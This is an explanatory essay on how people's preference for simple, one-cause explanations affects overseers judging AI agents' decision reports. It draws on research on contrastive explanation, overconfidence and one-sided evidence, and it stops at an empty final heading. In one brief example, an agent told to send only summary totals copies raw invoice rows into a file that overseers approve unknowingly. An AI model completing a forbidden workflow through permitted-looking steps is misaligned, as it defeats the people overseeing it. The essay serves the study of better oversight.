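# Human preference for simple explanations and its cost in overseeing AI decisions

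## What an AI decision report asks of its reader

A decision report is a short account that an AI system gives a person of what it has decided or proposes to do, and why. The person who reads it, the overseer, can approve the decision, refuse it or ask for more information. Psychologists have found two things that affect how well anyone can do this job. People can weigh only a few reasons at once, and they tend to favour explanations with fewer causes, sometimes even when one with more causes is several times as probable. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review of the social science on explanation, lists this simplicity preference among the main criteria by which people judge explanations, along with probability, generality (how many events the explanation covers) and coherence with what they already believe.

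### Why the reports exist

AI agents, programs that carry out a task through many steps they choose themselves, now do more than anyone can comfortably watch. The evaluation group METR tracks this with the time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that an agent is expected to complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. In METR's original plot, that length doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the plot in November with tasks that would take people far longer, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

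A job that falls within an agent's time horizon may still need human oversight. METR (2026) warned in January that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. An agent that needs half as many interventions will probably also fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take more human labour to fix. Models also remain weaker at tasks where success can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the results useful. An overseer has to judge work of this kind without an automatic test.

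Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, describe how users who delegate work to an agent stop making each decision and start supervising a long run, with the evidence scattered across messages, tool outputs and intermediate files. In one of their examples, an agent drops incomplete records from a dataset. The choice may be reasonable, but it changes the population that the analysis describes, and the user may never notice. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight that includes the ability to interpret a system's output and override it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, doubt that people can meet such demands with present tools. An approver has to assess each decision as an expert would while keeping track of the agent's goals, plan and earlier actions, which puts a heavy load on working memory, the limited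 store for what a person is currently thinking about.

The usual approval prompt is little help because it shows a single action without what led up to it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent told to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it, and neither the file's name nor the auditor's address gives the overseer a reason to object. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) draws on 290 problem reports. In 31 of them, prompts showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. In 80, including some of the same reports, users had let the agent act without asking for approval.

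People seem to engage more when they are shown a plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of prompts for a single action but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Those figures don't show whether the rejections were right, and most single actions are probably safe. Anthropic has since handed most single-action checks to an automated classifier, but still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a similar shift across agent platforms, which are adding plan review, stated uncertainty and flags on irreversible actions to the old choice of approve or reject. Overseers are therefore increasingly reading summaries of what the agent weighed, and reading them when the stakes are high.

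### Diagnosis and justification

Suppose an AI agent looks after the computers that hold a company's orders. It finds that a data service has become slow and is losing records. After some hours of tests, it tells its overseer in a few lines that the storage controller, which manages traffic between the server and its disks, is failing. It says this explains both faults and proposes replacing the controller.

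Another possible explanation is that a worn cable is slowing the service and a faulty driver, the software the operating system uses to control the hardware, is losing the records. The controller (A) explains both faults, while the cable (B) and the driver (C) explain one each.

The agent's few lines contain both a diagnosis and a justification, which are easy to confuse. The diagnosis is the claim about what caused the situation, that the controller is failing. The justification is the case for replacing the controller rather than swapping the cable and reinstalling the driver, moving the records to a spare machine, or waiting for the weekend. How good the justification is depends on whether the diagnosis is true, and also on costs, risks and how easily someone could reverse the step.

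Nearly all the experiments on the number of causes concern diagnosis. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) gave participants a puzzle with the same structure as the controller case, in which one imaginary disease explains two symptoms and two other diseases explain one each. Participants chose an explanation but did not have to authorise a treatment, compare its price with another's or answer for the outcome. Such results therefore bear directly on how an overseer chooses an explanation, but only indirectly on how the overseer decides what to do about it.

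### How two causes can be more probable than one

The base rate of a cause is how often it occurs in the population, before anyone knows anything about the case at hand. Say the company's logs cover 10,000 machines of this type, and that at any given time 1 in 1,000 has a failing controller, 1 in 10 has a worn cable and 1 in 20 has a faulty driver. (The numbers are invented.)

The joint probability of B and C is the probability that a machine has both problems. If the two are independent, meaning that a worn cable makes a faulty driver neither more nor less likely, the joint probability is the product of the base rates:

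1/10 × 1/20 = 1/200

About 50 machines in 10,000 have both a worn cable and a faulty driver, and about 10 have a failing controller, so the explanation with two causes is five times as likely as the explanation with one.

These are prior probabilities, the probability of each explanation before the evidence is considered. Posterior probabilities take the evidence into account, which here is that the service is slow and is losing records. For simplicity, assume that each cause always produces its faults, that nothing else produces them, and that machines with all three problems are too rare to matter. Then about 60 machines in 10,000 show both faults. Ten of them have a failing controller, so the posterior probability of A is 10/60, or about 17%, up from a prior of 0.1%. The other 50 have both B and C, so the posterior probability of that combination is 50/60, or about 83%, up from 0.5%. The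 evidence has made the agent's diagnosis far more probable, but B and C together are still five times as probable as A.

Bayes' rule is the general form of this step. It multiplies each explanation's prior by its likelihood, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the explanation is true, and rescales the results so they add up to one. In the example both likelihoods are 1, so the ratio stays at five to one. If a worn cable slowed the service only half the time, the 50 machines would become 25 and the ratio would fall to 2.5 to one. The count of 50 also assumes that the two faults are independent, but old machines might tend to have both worn cables and bad drivers. If a fifth of the machines with worn cables had a faulty driver, the joint probability would be 1/10 × 1/5, or 1/50, which gives 200 machines against the controller's 10.

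A one-cause explanation can be more probable than a two-cause one. If all three causes had the same base rate of 1 in 100, the controller would be at fault in 100 machines out of 10,000, and the cable and driver together in just one. Lombrozo acknowledged that people who choose one disease over two may be assuming similar base rates, in which case their choice is correct. People may also use simplicity as a cue to priors they don't know, as Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) discuss. Diseases are rare, for example, so having one is generally likelier than having two. *From Probability to Consilience* (2020) likewise places simplicity in the prior. Simplicity is a useful cue, but a reader wouldn't need it if given the actual base rates, which the agent's message about the controller left out.

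An overseer can accept an agent's diagnosis and still be right to refuse its proposal. Suppose replacing the controller takes the service offline for six hours, while swapping the cable and reinstalling the driver takes half an hour. If the controller has a 17% chance of being at fault, trying the quicker repair first takes the service offline for an average of 0.5 + (1/6 × 6) = 1.5 hours. Starting with the controller takes 6 + (5/6 × 0.5), or about 6.4 hours. Even if the controller were five times as probable as the pair, the quicker repair should still come first, because it would average 5.5 hours offline against 6.1.

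### Confidence, reliance and satisfaction

Calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. A well-calibrated overseer who feels 80% sure about each of 100 approvals gets about 80 of them right. One who feels 80% sure but gets only 60 right is overconfident. Good calibration alone doesn't show good judgment, because someone who guesses at random between two options and says they are 50% sure is perfectly calibrated.

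Researchers often use the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). It penalises both poor judgement and misplaced certainty. Lower is better, and someone who always reports 50% scores 0.25. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions to approve or deny an agent's actions, and measured errors, comprehension and confidence separately. With a conventional prompt, people approved 55% of the unsafe actions and had a Brier score of 0.210. When the screen restated the user's original restriction and spelled out the combined effect of the agent's steps, they approved 24% and scored 0.143. A plain log of the same facts in time order brought unsafe approvals down to 32.5%, so most of the reduction came from having more facts. The study was too small to establish that the restated screen's arrangement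 of those facts helped further.

Overreliance is the behaviour of accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, distinguishes it from under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice, and from appropriate reliance, which requires the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. People can overrely on a system without being overconfident. A harried overseer might approve the new controller despite serious doubts, and that would be overreliance if the cable and driver were to blame. Raees and Papangelis argue that trust ratings don't measure reliance either, because trust is a general attitude while reliance varies from case to case. A user who accepts everything from a fairly accurate system will usually be right, but will have shown no ability to catch its mistakes.

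Asking readers whether a report satisfied them does not show whether it helped them judge the decision correctly. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the best ages at which to claim US Social Security pensions. During practice, one group got no explanations, another got explanations with real information about the right choice, and a third got "placebic" ones, which sound like explanations but add nothing new. All three groups then worked on new cases without help. People who had received the informative explanations made smaller errors than the placebic group and earned larger accuracy bonuses than either other group, yet the two groups with explanations rated them equally satisfying. In a companion piece, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) contend that most explanations raise satisfaction whatever their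 quality or correctness. Learning a pension rule differs from approving an agent's plan, but satisfaction ratings have the same limitation in any setting. They don't compare people's certainty with their record of right answers, as measures of calibration and overconfidence do, or their acceptance of an output with whether it was correct, as measures of overreliance do.

A small study of actual agent output suggests that confidence can mislead in the same way. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) built an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and asked 12 employees of a technology firm to judge whether the agent's answers were correct. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 73% with the ordinary display to 77% with the new one. But when people wrongly accepted a bad answer, their average confidence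 was 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary display. Twelve people are too few to estimate the size of this effect reliably, but a designer who measured only users' confidence would have considered the new interface a success.

There are three views on what the agent should have written about the controller. The first is that it should have written a short contrastive report, explaining why it chose this option rather than a particular alternative and citing only the differences between the two, because that is how people explain things to one another. The second is a worry that readers will approve a short report with a single cause without good reason, because they take its simplicity as a sign of truth. The third is that people can weigh too few considerations for a change in the report's length to help, so the weighing should not be left to the reader.

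## The case for short contrastive reports

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. Someone who asks why Bob flew to Paris may want to know why he didn't take the train, why he didn't fly somewhere else, or why someone else didn't go instead. A good answer to one of these questions may be useless for the others. Lavelle, Botterill and Lock use this example in *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem* (2012) to introduce a theory from the philosopher Peter Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990). In Lipton's theory, the question is "why P rather than Q?", where P (the fact) is what happened and Q (the foil) is the alternative.

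When an overseer who has to approve a repair asks "why replace the controller?", they are implicitly asking why to choose that repair over the others available.

### The difference condition

Lipton's difference condition requires an answer to "Why P rather than Q?" to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of the case where Q failed to happen. His example, in *Making a Difference*, is the philosopher David Lewis's choice to go to Monash University in Australia rather than to Oxford in 1979. If Monash invited Lewis and Oxford did not, the invitation explains the choice. If both universities invited him, the Monash invitation was still a cause of the trip, but it doesn't explain why he went there rather than to Oxford. His wish to be near good friends doesn't explain it either, because he had good friends in both places.

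Lewis had proposed a looser test, which requires only that an answer cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q. Lipton objected that the Monash invitation passes this test even if Oxford also sent one, because an invitation from Monash would not have caused a trip to Oxford.

The agent's message about the controller has the same weakness, because its one argument, that the controller explains both faults, is equally true of the cable and driver together. Lipton was writing about the causes of events rather than reasons for a diagnosis, but his test also applies here, because an argument that supports the rival equally well gives the overseer no reason to choose between them. To meet the difference condition, the agent would have needed another argument, and the obvious one, the base rates, favours the cable and driver.

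A foil also keeps an answer short by letting it leave out everything the two cases have in common, including things the person asking doesn't know about. Lipton imagines God giving the owner of a car that belches black smoke a complete explanation of the smoke. The owner might be no better off, since many causes of the smoke are also causes of the car's normal running, and removing one of them could stop the engine. An explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally omits those shared causes and identifies something worth repairing.

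### How people explain things to each other

Miller's review, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, argued that AI researchers should build on this work instead of their own intuitions about good explanations. It surveyed more than 250 publications and concluded that everyday explanations are contrastive, selected and social.

The evidence that why-questions are contrastive includes user studies by Lim and Dey, in which people using software that adapts to its surroundings often asked "why not ...?". Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber do not think every why-question has a foil. They argue that people ask some questions simply to learn how a fact fits into the world, and ask contrastive ones when something surprises them. An overseer choosing between repairs has a foil on either view.

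Complete explanations are unmanageable, so people select from an event's causes. The psychologist Denis Hilton diagrammed the causes in a story about a fatal car accident. The story was only a few paragraphs long, but the diagram contained more than 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant to the accident. People asked to explain such an event pick one or two causes, and they tend to pick unusual ones. As Miller notes, faulty seals seem a better explanation of the 1986 Challenger disaster than oxygen in the atmosphere, although the shuttle could not have exploded without oxygen.

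Explanations are social because they pass knowledge from one person to another, so a good explanation depends on what the listener already knows. Miller describes an experiment in which Slugoski and colleagues gave people a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight. The participants explained the assault to someone who supposedly knew about George, about the circumstances of the fight, or about neither. They chose causes they thought the listener didn't know. This fits the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which include giving as much information as the listener needs and no more.

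Nobody in these experiments had to approve a machine's decision. Miller expects the findings to carry over to AI partly because, as de Graaf and Malle argue, people assign human-like traits to artificial agents and so will expect the same kind of explanation from them that they expect from people. That is a reasonable guess about what overseers will find natural, but it doesn't show whether such explanations help them decide well.

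### Subtracting what the options share

The difference condition gives no rule for handling several differences. Lipton acknowledged that real cases seldom have only one, and left open what an explanation should cite when some differences favor one outcome and some favor the other. For a choice between two options, simple arithmetic is one way to decide what to cite.

Suppose the agent scores each option on a list of n considerations. Each consideration has a weight, w, for how much it matters. Option P has a value, p, on each consideration, and option Q has a value, q. An option's score is the sum of weight times value:

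score(P) = w1 × p1 + w2 × p2 + … + wn × pn

score(Q) = w1 × q1 + w2 × q2 + … + wn × qn

Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

score(P) − score(Q) = w1 × (p1 − q1) + w2 × (p2 − q2) + … + wn × (pn − qn)

Where the options tie, the bracket is zero, so the term is zero whatever its weight. We can write the remaining terms as d1, d2 and so on, starting with the largest. Each d favours P if it is positive and Q if it is negative, and the terms add up to the difference between the two scores.

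*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* gives a small example of this, an imaginary program that identifies insects and spiders from pictures. In the program's model, flies and beetles both have six legs and two wings, but flies have five eyes and beetles have two. An explanation of why the program labelled a picture "fly" rather than "beetle" should mention only the eyes.

For the company's server, let P be swapping the cable and reinstalling the driver, which was the better option on the earlier figures, and let Q be replacing the controller. The weights below run from 1 to 5 and the values from 0 to 10, with higher values better. All are illustrative, though the values in the first two rows roughly follow the earlier probabilities and repair times.

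| Consideration | Weight | P: cable and driver | Q: controller | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of curing both faults | 5 | 8 | 2 | d1 = +30 |
| Time offline | 3 | 9 | 2 | d2 = +21 |
| Protection against a later controller failure | 2 | 3 | 8 | d3 = −10 |
| Price of parts | 1 | 9 | 3 | d4 = +6 |
| Diagnosis explains both faults | 4 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Backup protects existing records | 5 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
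| Technician available tonight | 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Parts and software to hand | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Ease of undoing the repair | 4 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Warranty stays valid | 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Staff can take orders by phone meanwhile | 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Monitoring will quickly show whether it worked | 3 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

P scores 301 and Q scores 254. The eight ties contribute 219 points to each total, and the four differences add up to 47, which is exactly the gap. The agent's original argument, that its diagnosis explains both faults, is one of the ties. A contrastive report would need only the top four rows:

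"I recommend swapping the cable and reinstalling the driver rather than replacing the controller. This is about five times as likely to fix both faults, takes the service offline for half an hour instead of six hours, and costs less. The old controller would stay in place and could fail later."

Cutting twelve considerations to four loses no information about which repair is better. Cutting further does lose some, although leaving out the price of parts would omit only 6 of the 47 points. A report that gave just one or two reasons, as people usually do in everyday explanations, would also lose some of this information.

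Setting out the full merits of each repair side by side would not save the reader as much work. Miller points out that two complete explanations make no use of the contrast, because the reader still has to find the differences. Some designers have already made explanations that highlight only the dimensions on which two choices differ. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested such explanations in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*.

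The subtraction is exact only if each consideration counts independently of the others. For example, a backup might matter more during a six-hour outage than a half-hour one. The repairs would then no longer tie on the backup, and it would belong in the report. The result also shows only how the repairs compare. If there were no backup, both repairs might be too risky to start, but the report would leave this out because it applies equally to both.

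### The argument from limited attention

An overseer with unlimited time could do this subtraction alone, but overseers are busy, and people can weigh only a few considerations at once. Suppose a reader takes in four of the twelve items, and the list is in no particular order, so any four are equally likely. The chance of missing d1, the most important, is two in three. The chance of missing all four differences is 70 in 495, or about one in seven, and a reader who missed them all would think the two repairs equally good. The chance of catching all four is 1 in 495, whereas the same reader would see all four in the short report.

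Real readers don't pick items at random, and an experienced engineer would look for the repair time straight away. But that engineer would still be repeating a search the agent has already done. Miller likewise argues that complete explanations burden the listener too much. Miller's later paper *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), which shares Lipton's title, adds that contrastive explanations are also less demanding to give.

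Extra items can also distort the judgement of someone who reads every one. In a study by Tetlock and Boettger that Miller reviews, people predicted a student's grades after learning that he studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Adding irrelevant facts about the student made the predictions less extreme, raising them if he studied 3 hours and lowering them if he studied 31. This "dilution effect" disappeared when Tetlock and colleagues told participants that the facts were selected at random, which suggests that people had given the facts weight because they assumed someone had a reason for mentioning them.

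An overseer may well make the same assumption about an agent's report. If so, listing eight points on which the two repairs tie would make them look closer than they are. Predicting a student's grades is very different from approving a repair, so the size of this effect on overseers is unknown, but padding a report with true facts that apply to both repairs can't be assumed to be harmless.

### When people prefer the joint cause

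Wang and Zhu (2019), in *The Preference for Joint Attributions Over Contrast-Factor Attributions in Causal Contrast Situations*, found that when an experimenter puts two cases side by side, most people don't choose the differing factor as the explanation. This counts against the view that people naturally explain things by citing differences.

In their first experiment, 80 Chinese college students read about a drifting sailboat. On one trip the current carried the boat to point C. On another, the current and a wind together carried it to point E. Half the students read about both trips and were asked what the boat's arrival at E was due to, compared with its arrival at C. The answer is the wind, because the current was there both times. Only 6 of the 40 chose the wind, while 30 chose the current and the wind, and 4 chose the current, the wind and the sailboat. The other 40 students read only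 about the second trip and answered similarly, with 31 choosing the current and the wind and 9 choosing all three.

In their second experiment, Wang and Zhu gave another 80 students everyday cases, such as a stone that breaks a piece of glass but not a steel plate. The students could attribute the breakage to the stone, the glass or both jointly. Students who saw no contrasting case gave joint answers 74% of the time. For students who saw one, the figure was 68% when the contrast was in the object acting (a stone rather than tofu) and 66% when it was in the object acted on (glass rather than steel).

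A defender of contrastive reports can set aside much of the second experiment because its question was not contrastive. It asked students what the breaking of the glass was due to, not why the glass broke rather than the steel plate. Wang and Zhu expect that the second question would lead people to cite the brittleness of the glass. Even so, none of the students who saw the stone and glass alone attributed the breakage to the glass, but 40% did after reading that the same stone had failed to break a steel plate.

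The sailboat result is harder to dismiss because that question did call for a comparison. But it was a single question, and students could have taken it to be about everything that carried the boat to E. The comparison also seems to have led a few students to choose the wind alone, which nobody did without it. Wang and Zhu reported that the contrast had no effect, but their test grouped the wind-only answers with all other answers except "current and wind", so it could not detect this shift.

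Lipton's account can make sense of both answers. People often want an explanation to be sufficient, meaning that it guarantees the outcome, and Lipton argued that a contrastive explanation provides "sufficiency on the cheap" because the comparison holds so much fixed. Given the current, the wind is enough to explain why the boat reached E rather than C. Someone who already knows about the current needs to hear only about the wind, while someone who doesn't may reasonably want both. Only 13 of the 80 students chose the option that listed everything, including the sailboat.

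The experiments weaken the claim that contrastive reports suit people because people explain things that way themselves. They don't affect the subtraction of shared causes, because the facts that separate two repairs are the same whatever kind of answer readers prefer. If overseers also want the shared causes, the agent can add them in one sentence: "Either diagnosis would explain both faults, and a backup is ready for either repair."

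## The case that short reports win approval they have not earned

The agent's message about the controller names a single cause, and the overseer can read it in ten seconds. People who distrust short reports expect the overseer to approve it for those very reasons, although the cable and driver are more likely to be at fault. Their argument is a chain of claims:

- Readers like accounts with few parts.
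- They take the liking for a sign that the account is true.
- They don't notice what the account leaves out.
- They therefore approve with more confidence than the report supports.

Any of these four claims could be false, and a chain of fairly reliable claims can still be unreliable. If each claim held 80% of the time when the ones before it held, all four would hold only 41% of the time.

A problem can also remain when a middle step in the chain fails. An overseer may find a report clumsy and unconvincing but still not notice that it omits a rival diagnosis. If people overlook omissions and become overconfident, any incomplete report is risky, however many causes it cites. People's preference for few causes matters only to the narrower concern that simple reports are the most dangerous.

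### Taking a feeling for a sign of truth

A good explanation gives people a feeling of understanding. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argued that this feeling comes partly from overconfidence and hindsight bias, and is a poor guide to whether the explanation is true. The physician Galen presumably had it when he blamed melancholy on black bile, and so did Ptolemy when he put the earth at the centre of the universe. Trout suspects that it also underlies standards such as simplicity, and cites James Watson's remark that "a structure this pretty just had to exist", made about his and Crick's model of DNA, which was correct.

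People explain events after they have happened, so their explanations are subject to hindsight bias. In a study that Trout describes, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people to estimate how likely various outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 trip to China and the Soviet Union were, and later asked them to recall their estimates. After three to six months, 84% showed the bias. They remembered giving higher chances than they had to things they believed had happened, and lower chances to things they believed had not. An overseer who has just read that the controller is failing may likewise feel that slow service and lost records were always to be expected from a failing controller.

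Trout's most worrying suggestion is that people may take the feeling as a cue to stop looking. An overseer can always ask the agent for more information, but has little reason to once the matter seems settled.

The historical examples show that the feeling can accompany a false explanation, but not how often it does, and Trout concedes that Darwin found natural selection satisfying too. The evidence on overconfidence is more useful because it includes rates. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people which of two causes of death was more frequent and what odds they would give that their answer was right. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) report in *Facts vs. Fears* that people who gave even odds were right 53% of the time. At 100 to 1 they were right 73% of the time, and at a million to one or more, 90%. People were far too sure of themselves, but the answers they were surest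 of were still right more often, so on those figures confidence is a weak sign of truth. De Regt (2004), in *Discussion note*, also opposed Trout's conclusion and defended a pragmatic idea of understanding that matters to knowledge.

### Causes missing from the diagram

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. In *Fault trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used one for a car that won't start. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each. Two more groups did the same with diagrams that lacked three of the six named branches.

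Slovic and colleagues report that students with the full tree put 7.8 failures in 100 under "all other problems" and 39 under the starting system, ignition and mischief combined. Students whose diagram lacked those three branches should therefore have put 46.8 under "all other problems", but they put only 14. They assigned most of the difference to causes still on the diagram, raising the battery from 26.4 to 43.2 and the fuel system from 19.3 to 30.9. Students whose diagram lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches put 22.7 under "all other problems" instead of 61.1. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

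Expertise helped less than one might hope. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience put 21.5 under "all other problems", but the answers of mechanics who saw the full tree implied 44.1. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students, which seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems" and students with the same diagram moved only 16%. But there were only 29 mechanics. They also still left out more than half of the missing share, even though a mechanic knows that ignition systems fail, just as an engineer who oversees servers knows that cables wear out.

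It's less clear why this happens. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested availability (missing causes don't come to mind), ambiguity and credibility as explanations. If credibility plays a part, readers may be reasoning sensibly, since a competent person drawing a fault tree would normally include the main causes. It would be sensible to infer the same from an agent's report if the agent is good at choosing what to report, but the overseer often can't tell whether it is.

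People also overestimate how well they understand the causes they are shown. Waytz (2017) writes in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth* that most people would say they understand how a refrigerator works, but would stammer if asked to explain it step by step. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this illusion in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method. Participants rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell. People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

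An overseer could easily have this illusion about a storage controller. "The controller is failing" sounds like an explanation of lost records even to someone who couldn't say how a controller loses them. But Rozenblit and Keil's participants rated their own knowledge, not someone else's report. The fall in their ratings also has other possible explanations. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts work. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion, so people can become more modest about a particular explanation without running into its gaps.

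### Confidence after hearing one side

Overlooking an omission would do less harm if people with partial information were suitably unsure of their judgments. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, tested whether they are. They gave 137 students six simplified legal cases. One group, the "jury", read the background and both parties' arguments, then voted. The others read only the background in some cases, and the background plus one party's arguments in the rest. Everyone predicted how many of 20 jurors had sided with the plaintiff, and gave a range they were 90% sure contained the true number.

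People who read only one side had ample opportunity to correct for what they hadn't seen. The researchers told them repeatedly that the jury had read both sides. The arguments contained no facts beyond those in the background, and the other party's case was easy to guess.

Students still leaned towards the side they had read. They predicted 12.3 votes for the plaintiff after reading the plaintiff's arguments and 9.5 after reading the defendant's, while the jury group predicted 11.3. Students who read one side also gave narrower ranges, 10.4 votes wide on average compared with the jury group's 11.1. Their predictions were no more accurate, and those who had read the plaintiff's side were less accurate. The difference in confidence is real but small, about 6% of the width. It appeared again when the researchers showed 203 other students videos of actors playing the lawyers. The ranges were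 then 7.9 votes wide for students who saw one side and 8.6 for the jury group, and the gap between the predictions of the two one-sided groups grew to nearly five votes.

This preference was strongest when the two sides were about equally persuasive. That is a problem for oversight, because a company most needs a person's judgement on close decisions.

In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) asked 1,261 people whether a school whose water supply was drying up should merge with another. A control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. The other participants read the neutral point and only the three arguments on one side, with no warning that anything was missing.

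People who had read about half the material felt just as well informed as the control group and rated their competence to decide equally highly. But their recommendations depended heavily on what they had read. About 88% of those who saw only the arguments for a merger favoured it, as did 23% of those who saw only the arguments against and 55% of the control group. The average confidence of people who had read about half the material was 71 out of 100, compared with 65 for the control group.

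Some participants who had read only one side's arguments then read the other side's. Most kept their original recommendation, but enough changed it that these groups ended up favouring a merger about as often as the control group, and their confidence fell from 71 to 67. This suggests that a one-sided first report needn't do lasting damage if the missing arguments arrive before the decision. Gehlbach and colleagues note that participants probably had no strong prior opinions about an invented school, which would have made their minds easier to change.

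Some readers will find the main result obvious, as the researchers expected, because people who don't know that three arguments are missing have no reason to feel badly informed. But an overseer reading an agent's summary is often in the same position.

### Short and one-sided are different faults

A brief report has few words or details, while a one-sided report leaves out what counts against its conclusion. The contrastive report on the two repairs was brief but not one-sided, because it mentioned that the old controller would stay in place and could fail later. An agent could also write a ten-page report in favour of replacing the controller that was one-sided because it left out the cable. People often cite the same experiments against both faults, so it matters whether each experiment varied brevity or one-sidedness.

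| Study | What some participants lacked | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Brenner and colleagues | One party's arguments | Mainly one-sidedness |
| Gehlbach and colleagues | Half the arguments, all from one side | One-sidedness and amount together |
| *Fault trees*, missing branches | Half the named causes | Omission of causes |
| *Fault trees*, level of detail | Detail about the causes shown | Brevity |
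| Rozenblit and Keil | Nothing; they explained items themselves | Neither |

Only the comparison of levels of detail tests brevity itself. Adding detail to the whole tree, or to some of its branches, changed people's perceptions little, whereas removing branches changed their estimates a lot. This suggests that an agent can safely shorten its description of a worn cable to a few words, but can't safely leave the cable out of its report.

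In Brenner and colleagues' experiment, students had the least text when they read only the background, so if brevity by itself made people confident, their ranges should have been narrowest then. Those ranges averaged 10.8 votes, wider than the 10.4 for students who had also read one party's arguments. The order of the cases may explain the difference, because the cases with background alone always came first and these students' ranges narrowed as they went along. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that less text means more confidence.

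More text can even make things worse. In a 1965 experiment that Brenner and colleagues discuss, Oskamp gave people more and more information, and their confidence rose while their accuracy stayed essentially the same. The new information mostly agreed with the old, whereas the two sides in a lawsuit contradict each other. Brenner and colleagues conclude that confidence depends mainly on how consistent the information is. If they are right, ten pages that all favour the controller would make an overseer more confident than the agent's few lines did, without giving the overseer better reason to be.

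The general psychology research gives much stronger reason to worry about reports that omit alternatives and objections than about reports that are short. Its evidence comes from students predicting votes, people advising an imaginary school and drivers thinking about cars. None of them had to approve a machine's decision or live with the result, so only experiments with AI explanations can show whether overseers behave the same way.

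### What a report should disclose

Those who accept the chain of claims want a decision report to state how much it leaves out and how probable the rival account is. The agent's message might then have read:

"A failing controller would explain both faults, but so would a worn cable together with a faulty driver. Based on the failure rates in our logs, I estimate a 17% chance that the controller is the cause and an 83% chance that the cable and driver are. I left out eight considerations on which the two repairs are equal."

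The experiments suggest that some of these measures would help more than others. A general warning that information is missing does little. The fault tree instructions told participants that the named categories probably didn't cover everything, and every diagram had a branch for other problems. Brenner and colleagues warned their readers repeatedly. People in both studies still didn't correct enough for the missing information.

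Making people think about the other side worked better. In their last experiment, Brenner and colleagues gave 149 students one party's arguments in each of two cases. Before predicting the vote, half of the students were asked whether they expected the other party's arguments to be weaker or stronger. This question shrank the gap between the predictions of those who read the plaintiff's side and those who read the defendant's from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, these students expected the unseen arguments to be only slightly weaker, so the bias seems to have come from not considering the other side rather than from assuming its arguments were weak. Most of them also said they would feel more confident if they had seen both sides, the opposite of what happened in the earlier experiments. People may therefore be poor judges of how a report will affect them.

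This evidence suggests that naming the cable and driver would help more than counting omissions. The count may not mean much, because one omitted rival can reverse the decision while eight omitted ties don't affect which repair is better. However, nobody in these experiments was told the rival's probability, so it is a reasonable guess that the 83% would correct an overseer's judgement.

Defenders of short reports reply that even a long report leaves things out, and that an agent can disclose only the omissions it knows about. If it never considered the cable, it will not mention it, even as an omission. A longer report also makes the decisive fact easier to miss, as the full list of twelve considerations would.

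Besides diluting the facts that matter, a longer list can make one cause seem more important than it is. In *Fault trees*, people gave a cause more importance when the diagram split it into two branches. An agent that listed a worn chip and a faulty power supply as separate ways for the controller to fail might make the controller seem a more likely cause without adding any evidence that it failed. A report can give the rival cause's probability in one sentence, and a defender of short reports can accept that addition and still object to the extra pages.

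## The case for not leaving the weighing to the reader

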